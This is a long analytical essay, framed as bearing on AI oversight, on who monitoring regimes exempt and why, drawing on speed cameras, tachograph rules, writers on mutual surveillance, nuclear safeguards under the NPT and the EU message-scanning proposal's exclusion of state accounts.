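# Who Monitoring Systems Leave Out, and What the Exemptions Show About AI Oversight

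## How monitoring systems come to cover some people and not others

A monitoring regime is the set of rules, tools and people through which one party records, reviews and acts on the conduct of another. In speed enforcement, for example, the rules are the speed limits, the tools are cameras and radar, and the people are the officials who send out the fines. A regime's scope is the set of actors and activities it covers. Anyone outside the scope has an exemption in a broad sense, which includes both drivers the law exempts and drivers the cameras cannot identify.

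AI has drawn new attention to this subject. The companies that sell AI models monitor their customers for misuse, while other people with access to the same models, including company staff and some government customers, may be under different rules or none. But the problem and most of the arguments about it are much older than AI.

### Routes out of scope

The easiest route to spot is a named exemption, where the rule itself lists who need not comply. In England and Wales, Section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* lifts speed limits from vehicles in use for fire and rescue, ambulance or police purposes, but only when keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder that use. The exemption covers the task rather than the driver, so an ambulance crew returning to the depot with nothing urgent to do has to keep to the limit. The offences of dangerous and careless driving also still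 apply to emergency drivers, as the Department for Transport pointed out in a press release about widening the exemption. Those offences are a compensating check, a different form of oversight that covers people the main regime leaves out.

Other exemptions arise because a definition, or a trigger (the event that makes a duty or penalty apply), leaves some people out. Belgian speed cameras photograph the front number plate, but motorcycles carry a plate only at the back, so speeding riders get no camera fine even though they break the same law as speeding car drivers. The roads agency and the interior minister's office both confirmed the gap, according to The Brussels Times' *Speeding motorcycles in Belgium escape camera fines*. The cameras photograph the front because front plates tend to be cleaner and lorries swap trailers, apparently not to favour motorcyclists.

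A gap like this can still be large. Victoria, in Australia, had a similar one, and bikesales' *Victorian camera boss digs in* reports figures from the state's road safety camera commissioner. Over three financial years from 2009 to 2012, the cameras detected about 50,000 speeding motorcyclists, and the authorities could not identify almost 20,000 of them. New Zealand has partly closed the gap. *Mobile safety cameras*, from the country's transport agency, NZTA, describes units that detect speeding in two directions, and the motorcycle magazine BRM warned its readers that the new cameras also photograph vehicles driving away.

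Size thresholds exempt anyone below a set size. European Union rules on driving and rest times, and on the tachographs that log a driver's hours, used to apply only to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. Since 1 July 2026 they have also applied to vans over 2.5 tonnes on international trips, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*. Purely domestic van transport remains exempt. Drivers of three-tonne vans were presumably as prone to fatigue before the change as after it. Weight is a proxy for risk that officials can check easily, but it matches risk imperfectly near the threshold.

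Monitoring can also leave people out when it depends on their consent. A police officer without a warrant can usually search a house only if the householder agrees. Since refusing has few consequences for the householder, the people with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. But a judge can grant a warrant over the householder's objection, so refusing doesn't always keep the police out. Where nothing like a warrant exists, the watched party in effect decides what is monitored.

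A regime can also cover somebody on paper while nobody keeps or reads the records. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) describes a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. The suspect said that a detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned him, but the suspect had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. The rules on interrogation already applied to the detective, but nobody could have enforced them without the recording. Schneier adds that police routinely film traffic stops for their own protection, and asks why the filming should end once the suspect is no longer a threat.

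How people come to be left out affects how easily others can challenge the omission. Opponents can find a named exemption in a published text and argue against it, but a gap in a definition or a missing record can last for years without anyone having to defend it.

### Reasons for leaving someone out

Five common reasons for exempting people from monitoring are secrecy, privilege, low risk, cost and sovereignty. Each can be valid but needs a different kind of evidence.

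Some people are exempt from monitoring because it would expose something worth hiding, such as the identity of an undercover officer. That need for secrecy can justify keeping records from the public, but it doesn't explain why there should be no records, or why a judge or a cleared inspector shouldn't see them. Another reason for exemptions is privilege, which protects certain relationships, such as that between client and lawyer, so that people can speak freely in them. Privilege is a convincing reason to exempt their conversations, but a much weaker one for exempting everything else the lawyer does.

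Exempting a group because it is low risk requires data collected as carefully for that group as for everyone else. Cost is often a sound reason for an exemption at first, but it can stop being one as circumstances change. A front-facing camera may once have been the sensible purchase, but New Zealand's two-way cameras mean that choice has to be justified again. Sovereignty, the principle that a state answers to no outside authority without its own agreement, explains why nobody can force an inspection on a government. It doesn't settle whether the government should agree to one. In judging that, it helps to know whether the same government demands inspections of others.

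Some tests apply whatever the reason. A sound exemption is about as wide as its reason and no wider, which is what makes Section 87 look respectable. The same reason should let out everybody to whom it applies, including people without influence. The exemption should lapse when the reason does, and someone outside the exempt group should be able to check the facts. An exemption that fails several of these tests, and whose beneficiaries drafted it, starts to look like self-protection. (Drafting alone proves little, since the people who understand a system best are often the people who run it.)

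Suspicious timing alone does not show that an exemption was a favour. In 2025 CBS reported that US airport security officials had taken the husband of Senator Jeanne Shaheen off a list of travellers due for extra scrutiny, under a programme called Quiet Skies, shortly after the senator spoke with the agency about him. The senator denies having had him removed (InDepthNH, *Sen. Shaheen Denies Having Husband Removed from Government Travel Watch List*, 2025). The timing is consistent with a favour, but also with officials correcting a poor listing, as they would have done for any traveller who reached them. Telling the two apart would require the agency's criteria for removal and some evidence of how it treated complaints from travellers with no tie to a senator.

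Four questions bring most of this out, and they can be put to any monitoring regime:

1. Who set the scope?
2. Who falls outside it, and by what route?
3. What reason did the rule-makers give, and did they apply it evenly?
4. What other check covers the people outside?

Parliament explicitly exempted British emergency drivers from speed limits, on the ground that a limit can get in the way of a rescue. The Department for Transport consulted on other services that wanted the same exemption, which at least gave them a hearing. Emergency drivers can still be prosecuted for dangerous or careless driving. Belgian motorcyclists, by contrast, escape camera monitoring because of a choice about where to position the cameras. Nobody offered a reason for sparing riders in particular, and the main check left is a police officer who happens to be at the roadside.

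### A worked example

How much an exemption matters depends on how many people it lets out and what they could do. Take a system with a million ordinary users and a thousand insiders, meaning people with privileged access, such as employees or administrators. The harm that escapes notice in each group is roughly

undetected harm = people × chance of misuse × harm × (1 − detection rate)

Here are some invented numbers, with harm in arbitrary units.

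| | Users | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of misuse per person | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected misuses | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harm per misuse | 1 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Undetected harm | 1 | 4 |

Outsiders outnumber insiders a thousand to one and account for a hundred times as many misuses. Insiders still cause four times as much undetected harm, because each insider misuse does fifty times as much damage and the monitors miss four in five of them.

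This result depends on the figure of 50. Undetected harm is equal in the two groups when 0.1 × harm × 0.8 = 1, which gives a harm of 12.5. If an insider can do less than 12.5 times the damage of a user, less harm goes undetected among insiders than among users, even though insiders are watched less closely and nine in ten user misuses are caught. A low detection rate for a privileged group therefore doesn't prove that the regime is badly designed. People may still resent it as unfair, but that is a separate complaint from bad design.

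With the same numbers, the monitors would catch on average nine misuses by users and 0.02 by insiders, a ratio of 450 to 1. Anyone who judged risk by counting these cases would conclude that insiders hardly matter, partly because hardly anyone was monitoring them. Claims of low risk therefore need care. Monitoring some randomly chosen insiders as closely as users for a while would provide better evidence.

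With no monitoring, the users would do 10 units of harm and the insiders 5, so it makes sense to watch the users. But extra effort prevents 500 times as much harm per person watched when it goes to the insiders. One more percentage point of detection prevents 0.1 units of harm across a million users and 0.05 units across a thousand insiders. Raising the insiders' detection rate from 0.2 to 0.8 would reduce their undetected harm to 1 unit, the same as the users'.

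The formula is crude. It counts detected harm as averted, even when the damage can't be undone, and it ignores both deterrence and the intrusion of being watched. The harm an insider could do is usually the hardest input to estimate, and much of any real dispute will be about it.

### Three versions of symmetric coverage

Symmetric coverage means monitoring the people who build, run or buy a system as well as those who use it. People who call for it can have quite different things in mind.

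Some people may want the same rules for everyone. In the example, insiders would then face the users' detection rate of 0.9, and their undetected harm would fall from 4 to 0.5. Uniform rules are simple and make it harder for a group to argue that it deserves an exemption. But they would also hold an ambulance on an emergency call to the ordinary speed limit. They don't guarantee equal coverage either, since Belgian riders and car drivers are already subject to the same speed laws but are not covered equally.

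Or they may want each side to be able to see the other, so that users can find out what insiders do with their access. This version does not determine how much misuse comes to light, which depends on whether anybody looks and whether those who look can do anything about it.

A demand for symmetry can also mean scrutiny in proportion to risk. New Zealand chooses camera sites in roughly this way. NZTA's *How we choose new safety camera locations* ranks stretches of road by their level of risk and by how traffic speeds compare with the limit. In the example, this principle leads to openly unequal treatment. An insider's expected harm is 0.005 units (a chance of 0.0001 times a harm of 50), against 0.00001 for a user, so insiders would get much closer scrutiny. The principle's weakness is that somebody has to measure the risk, and insiders often hold the data.

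### Bentham, Brin, Mann and Schneier

Mutual visibility has the longest literature of these versions. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham is best known here for a design that looks like its opposite. His *Panopticon*, written as a series of letters in 1787, describes a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds on the lodge let the inspector look out but kept prisoners from knowing whether anyone was there. But Bentham also took up the old question of who guards the guards. The head keeper could watch the junior keepers from the lodge as easily as he could watch the prisoners, so a prisoner mistreated by a junior keeper had some hope of redress.

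Bentham relied on visitors to watch the head keeper. A magistrate inspecting an ordinary prison of nine hundred cells has to open them one at a time, while the staff tidy the worst ones and coach the inmates. In the panopticon, the magistrate would walk into the lodge and see everything at once. Bentham also wanted to admit the general public, which he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", and did not care whether people came out of duty or curiosity.

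In a footnote, Bentham allows that a prison might in some cases forbid all conversation between visitors and prisoners, which leaves a gap in the scheme. The public could then see a quiet, orderly building but hear nothing from the people best placed to complain about it. Bentham also asks who would object to publicity except people whose motives are the best argument for it. But an objection to publicity is not a reliable sign of self-protection, because people with nothing to hide often object to being watched.

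In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of the 1990s book *The Transparent Society*, David Brin observes that when privacy and accountability conflict, people want privacy for themselves and accountability for everyone else. The same groups switch sides depending on whose records are at stake. Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, asks the reader to picture two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the camera control room. Brin thinks the only real choice is who gets to look, because the cameras are coming whatever the law says, and privacy laws will mostly drive them out of sight while the rich and the police keep using them.

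Brin also argues that openness can protect privacy. In a restaurant, diners mostly leave each other alone because a person who stares will be caught staring. If there were paper screens between the tables, a snoop could make a hole and watch through it without being caught. The example works because diners are roughly equals and embarrassment is enough to deter them, but embarrassment might not restrain a police department.

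In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave the name sousveillance, from the French for "below" and "to watch", to people using recording devices to observe the organisations that observe them. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. In 2001 Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and his students walked through the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city wearing cameras and displays, some hidden and some obvious, to see how staff would react.

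Staff in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores, objected more to performers wearing cameras than staff did in department stores, which had fewer. When performers asked about the dark domes on shop ceilings, one employee called them temperature sensors and a record store owner said they were light fittings. Objections faded when the performer seemed to have no control over the camera or spoke to a pretend boss through a headset. Mann and colleagues take this to mean that staff resist the challenge to their authority more than the picture-taking.

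The headset result supports that reading fairly well, since the camera was recording either way. The comparison between shops is weaker evidence because it comes from street performances, with no systematic count of reactions. Concern about theft also gives a casino or a jeweller an obvious reason to install cameras and to keep strangers from photographing the premises, so it could explain both.

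Schneier objects that none of this equalises power. A police officer who sees a citizen's identity card can search databases, open a record or put the citizen on a watch list, but a citizen who sees the officer's card can do nothing comparable. Similarly, when a doctor asks a patient to undress, it makes no sense for the patient to tell the doctor to go first.

Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the idea. If a citizen has power 1, an agency has power 2, and each holds 10 units of information about the other, the information is worth 10 to the citizen and 10², or 100, to the agency. If both disclose more until each holds 20 units, the information is worth 20 to the citizen and 400 to the agency. Equal disclosure has increased the agency's advantage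 from tenfold to twentyfold. Schneier concludes that forcing openness on government is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad. He wants cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but no mass surveillance of everyone else.

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies to Schneier that powerful people gain more from secrecy as well as from information, and that a society full of secrets is more frightening than a transparent one. This is a fair point against secrecy, but it doesn't refute Schneier, because mutual disclosure may be better than mutual secrecy and still widen the gap in power. Brin's better reply is that weak parties can combine. Campaign groups pool the power of their members, and societies have long set one elite against another, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against managers. Brin also claims that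 judges throw out the arrest every time police detain someone for filming them, which is surely too strong.

The two agree more here than their tone suggests. The MP3 recording changed the New York case because a defence lawyer could put it before a court, and the campaign groups and regulators Brin describes play a similar role. Seeing what powerful people do helps when someone who has seen it can hold them to account. That is a reason to ask whether other checks make up for missing monitoring, as well as whom the cameras cover.

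Brin and Schneier still disagree about exemptions. Brin asks who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite if only the powerful were monitored. He thinks elites probably would and that they would then exploit every exception. Schneier's essay suggests a partial answer because it singles out positions and occasions, such as a police officer questioning a suspect or a lawmaker meeting a lobbyist. An outsider can check whether someone holds public office, much as they can check whether an ambulance was on a call. This check is harder to apply to a private company, which may have considerable power over people without holding any office.

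## Nuclear inspections and the five states exempt from them

Brin's worry that the powerful would decide who goes unwatched fits nuclear inspection fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and does not require either of them to accept inspections.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires these other members, but not the five, to accept safeguards, which are the accounting rules, cameras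 and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

When the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the treaty in August 1967, President Lyndon Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, argued that the issue was now whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse, rather than whether some countries had nuclear weapons and others did not. The following January, Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, announced a complete text with an agreed safeguards article. Countries due for inspection had some influence on that article. A declassified State Department history shows that American negotiators thought the treaty had to let Euratom, the European nuclear community, keep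 its own inspections.

### How inspectors check a covered state

A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA design information on its facilities. Uranium that is not yet pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched is subject to lighter rules, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

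Plant operators then keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves. From time to time they measure what is actually there and compare it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. The books should show 110 kg. If the operators find only 107 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

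Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there and take their own measurements. Between visits, they rely on seals and on devices such as cameras and radiation monitors to show whether anyone has moved material. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

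Inspections aim for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", a phrase that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes from the model agreement. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a bomb could be made. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is 25 kg of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which would need more processing, it is 75 kg of the isotope. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

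The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state that wasted little in manufacture might make a bomb from less than the 8 kg threshold. Plutonium is also harder to account for at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there can't rely on accounting records alone.

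The system also works only if the state keeps letting inspectors in. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. At the end of July 2025, the agency told Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). For 2025, the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian sites, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026).

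The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement (US Department of Energy, 2021). The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the NPT exempts. A covered state may therefore escape enforcement if it is friendly with one of them.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. On routine inspections, they could go only to agreed points in facilities Iraq had declared.

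The rules allowed the IAEA to look further in some cases. It could verify that a declaration was complete as well as correct, and it could request a special inspection elsewhere. But it needed a reason to make the request, and its ordinary inspections were unlikely to provide one. Formally, Iraq was fully covered, but it could choose what the inspectors saw by choosing what to declare.

Similar trouble followed with North Korea. In an account of its strengthened system, the IAEA says such cases showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities, and that some remedies required new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually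 with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

States can refuse the protocol. By June 2025, 144 had one in force and another 47 with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In a state without a protocol, the IAEA can vouch only for the material the state has declared. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

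Some small states have also had an exemption, because they were considered low risk. Under the original small quantities protocol of 1974, states with little or no nuclear material skip most inspection procedures. But they also skip the initial report on how much material they have, and the IAEA cannot go in to check. The agency was therefore taking much of the evidence of low risk on trust. Its board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter version of the protocol, but 15 states still had the old one in 2024. The IAEA now draws no conclusions about such states, which puts some pressure on them to change. By June 2025, two more had changed.

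### What the five states offered

On 2 December 1967, before the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was complete, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He said the United States was not asking others to accept safeguards it would not accept itself. Some AI laws also have national-security exclusions.

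Johnson had a commercial reason as well as a diplomatic one. Countries including West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose industrial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In a later message about the agreement, President Jimmy Carter explained that the offer was meant to show that safeguards would not put any country at a commercial disadvantage. The United States signed the agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980.

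All five nuclear-weapon states now have voluntary offer agreements, under which the state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA selects some of them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nominates commercial plants for the list, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. Federal agencies remove any with direct national security significance, and Congress reviews the list before it goes to the IAEA. The state being monitored thus decides what counts as national security, although the American list is long and includes all the licensed plants that were not removed.

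The IAEA gives three main considerations for choosing which of the listed facilities to inspect. Inspecting one may fulfil another agreement the state has signed, or give inspectors practice with new methods and equipment. It may also save money, because checking material before it leaves an exporting country can make checks easier where it arrives. None of these has much to do with catching the five states diverting material. The five states may also withdraw material from safeguards as their agreements allow. The agency reported no withdrawals in 2023 from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom, which implies some in China or the United States.

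In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across all five states. In 2024 it checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. The ten facilities equal less than 1% of that total, though the counts come from different years and the larger one includes many minor sites. The five states have more than half of the world's power reactors.

Hiroshima for Peace reports that the agency's 2019 list of chosen sites included three facilities each in China, France and the United Kingdom, and one storage site each in Russia and the United States. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these states. The American regulator wrote in 2020 that the agency had inspected 12 of the regulator's licensed plants since 1980 and had selected none for inspection since 2010.

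The offer has mostly failed to achieve the purpose Johnson gave for it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concludes that "political and economic realities" compromised the ideal of equal treatment. American reactor operators have to be ready for inspectors who almost never come, while German and Japanese operators have received them routinely as a condition of doing business. But the IAEA carries out so few inspections in the United States partly by choice, and that choice is sensible. It spent about €162 million from its regular budget on verification in 2023, and visiting a power station in Ohio would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

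Other checks partly fill the gap. The NRC requires American plants to account for their material, and Euratom inspects civil plants in France. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the United Kingdom has reported that all its enrichment and reprocessing has been under international safeguards. These checks all concern civil material, and no international inspectorate covers the five states' weapons programmes.

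### Whether the treaty is discriminatory

The treaty treats its members unequally, and some governments objected from the start. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) record resistance from India and Brazil, including the view that the treaty was an affront to Brazilian sovereignty. Brazil stayed out until 1998, and India has never joined. Defenders of the treaty have three main replies.

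One argument for the exemption is that inspection cannot verify the absence of weapons in a state that may lawfully have them. This is a convincing reason not to run ordinary safeguards in the five states. The IAEA directs its effort according to how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon, and these five already have thousands of weapons. Even if an inspector proved that a French power station had diverted no nuclear material, France could still make plutonium for weapons elsewhere.

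But inspectors can verify more than the absence of weapons. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under arms control treaties, and later agreements let them count warheads on missiles. Inspectors can also confirm that material a state has declared surplus to its weapons programme stays out of it. Johnson's commercial argument also applies whatever inspectors might find, because it concerns who bears the burden of inspection. This reply therefore justifies exempting the five from a search for forbidden weapons, but not from all binding inspection.

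Defenders also say that the five would not have joined on equal terms. That is almost certainly right if equal terms means giving up their weapons. The treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had ratified it, and without them it would have lacked the two governments best able to press others to join.

The argument for the exemption is much weaker if equal terms means only inspection of civil plants. The United States offered to accept such inspections before the negotiations ended, and the United Kingdom did the same two days later. The Soviet Union was the obstacle, and it made no offer until 1982. France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992 despite the exemption, so for more than twenty years it was not enough to bring them in. All five have since accepted some inspection, so their earlier refusal is no longer good evidence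 of what they would refuse.

The need for consent helps explain how the exemption arose, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it. Every state had to consent to the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. The superpowers got different terms because the drafters especially wanted them to join. The exemption is also hard to remove. An amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can block a change to its own treatment.

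The remaining defense of the exemption is that it is half of a bargain. In Article VI, all parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. If the five kept that promise, the inequality would be temporary. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts.

None of the five has disarmed, though, and China has been building up its arsenal. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. A state without nuclear weapons is judged every year on whether it has kept its commitments, while the five mainly face criticism at review conferences, usually held every five years.

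The exemption makes it harder to strengthen inspections elsewhere. For the 2026 review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties submitted a paper stressing that legal obligations must remain distinct from voluntary measures. One such measure is the Additional Protocol, which many Western governments want to make the standard. Brazil, which has enrichment plants but has not adopted the protocol, said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament.

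## The EU message-scanning proposal and the exclusion of state accounts

In 2024, European governments drafted a rule that would have exempted the accounts of their own police, soldiers and intelligence services from a plan to search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The exemption never became law, whereas the nuclear powers have kept theirs for more than fifty years.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the plan on 11 May 2022. A temporary regulation from 2021 already let messaging companies scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material, as an exception to EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. Under the proposal, companies could be required to scan for images known to the authorities, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Opponents call the voluntary scheme "Chat Control 1.0" and the compulsory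 one "Chat Control 2.0".

### How a detection order would have worked

A company would have had to scan only after receiving a detection order. The details changed as national governments negotiated in the Council of the EU, where the presidency, which changes country every six months, writes the compromise drafts. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a Danish draft of 3 October, sets out the procedure, including safeguards added over three years.

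The company would first assess how likely abusers were to use its service, and take steps to reduce the risk. A national authority would then score the service on factors such as its size, design and users' habits, and class it as high, medium or low risk. If a high-risk service still posed a significant risk, the authority could draft a request for an order. The company could comment and would have to submit a plan for carrying out the order. A new agency, the EU Centre, would have four weeks to give an opinion. A judge or an independent administrative body would then weigh the evidence of abuse on the service against the harm to everyone else's rights. An order could last up to two years.

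To comply, the company would install Commission-approved software that would check pictures, videos and links against indicators from the EU Centre. For a known image, an indicator is in effect a digital fingerprint. The Danish draft left out text and audio, so it also left out most detection of grooming.

End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal were harder to cover, because only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. The draft therefore had the app check pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. The company had to ask for consent, but users who refused could no longer send pictures, videos or links, whereas a householder can turn away a police officer without a similar penalty.

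Patrick Breyer, a lawyer and former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, argues that the conditions were so broad that nearly every major service would have had to scan all its users' messages.

### The clause on state accounts

The exclusion appears in Council papers from the Belgian presidency of early 2024. A progress report of 7 June that year, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reports that the presidency had "endeavoured to clarify" that scanning should not reach state accounts. In the Danish draft, Article 7(8)(d) requires whoever issues an order to ensure that "detection does not apply to accounts used by the State for national security purposes". The clause also exempts accounts the State uses for military purposes or for maintaining law and order.

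The clause excluding state accounts has no stated reason of its own. The closest explanation is in recital 12a, an explanatory paragraph in the Council of the EU's draft of 28 May 2024 that remains in the Danish text. The recital excludes services closed to the public, such as a ministry's internal messaging system, because they carry less risk of abuse and hold confidential information, including classified information, professional secrets and trade secrets. The clause on state accounts goes further, since it would also protect a police officer's work account on a public service such as WhatsApp or Gmail.

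The exclusion probably has a legal reason too. The EU's founding treaty requires the Union to respect "essential State functions", including maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security, and the clause uses almost the same words. EU laws often have such carve-outs, such as the AI Act's exclusion of military systems. A government lawyer could have added this one without considering how well the scanners worked.

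The drafters had a stake in the outcome, though. Home affairs ministers led the negotiations for the governments, and a Council working party on policing reviewed the text in 37 meetings. Many of the people deciding whose messages to scan presumably came from ministries responsible for the police.

### Whether the exclusion showed distrust

Breyer says the clause proves that ministers "know exactly how unreliable and dangerous" the algorithms are and do not want to suffer the consequences of their own law.

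This follows only if officials who trusted the scanners would have included state accounts, and they probably wouldn't have. Even a scanner that never made a mistake would be extra software on phones that hold operational photographs, and an attacker who got into it might be able to read them. An intelligence service would want to keep it off its phones whatever the error rate. Because officials had a good reason to write the clause whether or not they trusted the scanners, the clause is weak evidence of what they thought about the scanners' accuracy.

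The Danish draft required the EU Centre to certify that scanning software for encrypted services could not weaken the encryption. Officials who fully trusted that certification would have had less reason to exclude state accounts to protect their secrets. The exclusion suggests that they saw some remaining security risk and would accept it for the public but not for the state. That may be defensible, because a leaked military plan can do more damage than a leaked holiday photo, but the drafts don't make that argument.

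The exclusion also probably would not have protected the state. Signal, the encrypted app's maker, argues that nobody can build a back door that lets in only the "good guys", and that scanning would expose officials and soldiers along with journalists and activists. An exempt officer's phone would probably still have the scanning software installed, but switched off. Signal would also need to know which accounts to skip, and a list of intelligence officers' accounts would be an attractive target for theft.

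The clause excludes accounts based on their purpose, so a police officer's or minister's private account would have stayed in scope. Breyer's charge that ministers were exempting themselves is therefore too strong.

Officials stated doubts about accuracy openly elsewhere in the drafts. The Belgian presidency proposed that companies report a possible new abuse image only after two hits, to reduce false positives. A Council of the EU note of 14 June 2024 would have let the Commission raise that number. Denmark later dropped the two-hit rule, citing technical uncertainty, but kept a safeguard requiring companies to hide the user's identity in reports of new images until a person had checked them.

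The clause seems wider than secrecy can justify. Intelligence services constantly handle secrets, but much routine police correspondence isn't classified. There might be a practical reason to exempt some police accounts, since officers who investigate child abuse have to send each other the images the scanners look for. But that would justify exempting specialist units rather than everyone who maintains law and order.

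The clause exempted these accounts only from scanning. A company that learned of abuse in another way, such as through a user's complaint, would still have had to report it, and ordinary criminal investigations would have continued. But the clause did not require police forces or armies to run their own scans in exchange.

### Doctors, lawyers and journalists

According to Breyer's summary, an earlier draft, leaked in 2024, also excluded "confidential information" such as professional secrets. That exclusion would have been hard to apply, because a scanner has to examine a picture to determine whether it is confidential. Exempting accounts avoids this problem, but the Danish draft exempts only state accounts.

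Recital 12a protects professional secrets only on closed services. The regulation would not have applied to two surgeons discussing a case on their hospital's internal system. But patients writing to surgeons, clients to lawyers and sources to journalists usually use public services, which the recital doesn't cover, even though these are the conversations that privilege exists to protect.

The Danish draft left out text and audio, so a lawyer's written advice and phone calls would not have been scanned, but photographs could have been. A source might photograph a leaked document, or a parent might send a paediatrician a picture of a child's rash, which software looking for new abuse material could wrongly flag. A judge could have added safeguards to a particular order, but the clause did not guarantee professionals an exemption.

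One argument for the difference is that a state can identify its own accounts fairly easily, while companies would struggle to verify every doctor and lawyer in the EU. Journalists often have no official register, and an abuser could pose as one. But the recital lists professional secrets alongside classified information as worth protecting, and only the state got an exclusion that applied on services open to the public. This unequal treatment is a better objection to the clause than Breyer's, because it doesn't depend on what officials privately believed.

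### The error figures

Patrick Breyer's press release puts false positive rates at 50–75%. His campaign page, *Chat Control*, gives similar figures and their sources. German federal police consider around 50% of the reports they receive criminally irrelevant, and Swiss federal police 80%. Ylva Johansson, then the EU commissioner in charge of the proposal, said police could not work with 75% of reports. In Ireland, only 20% of the reports received in 2020 contained actual abuse material.

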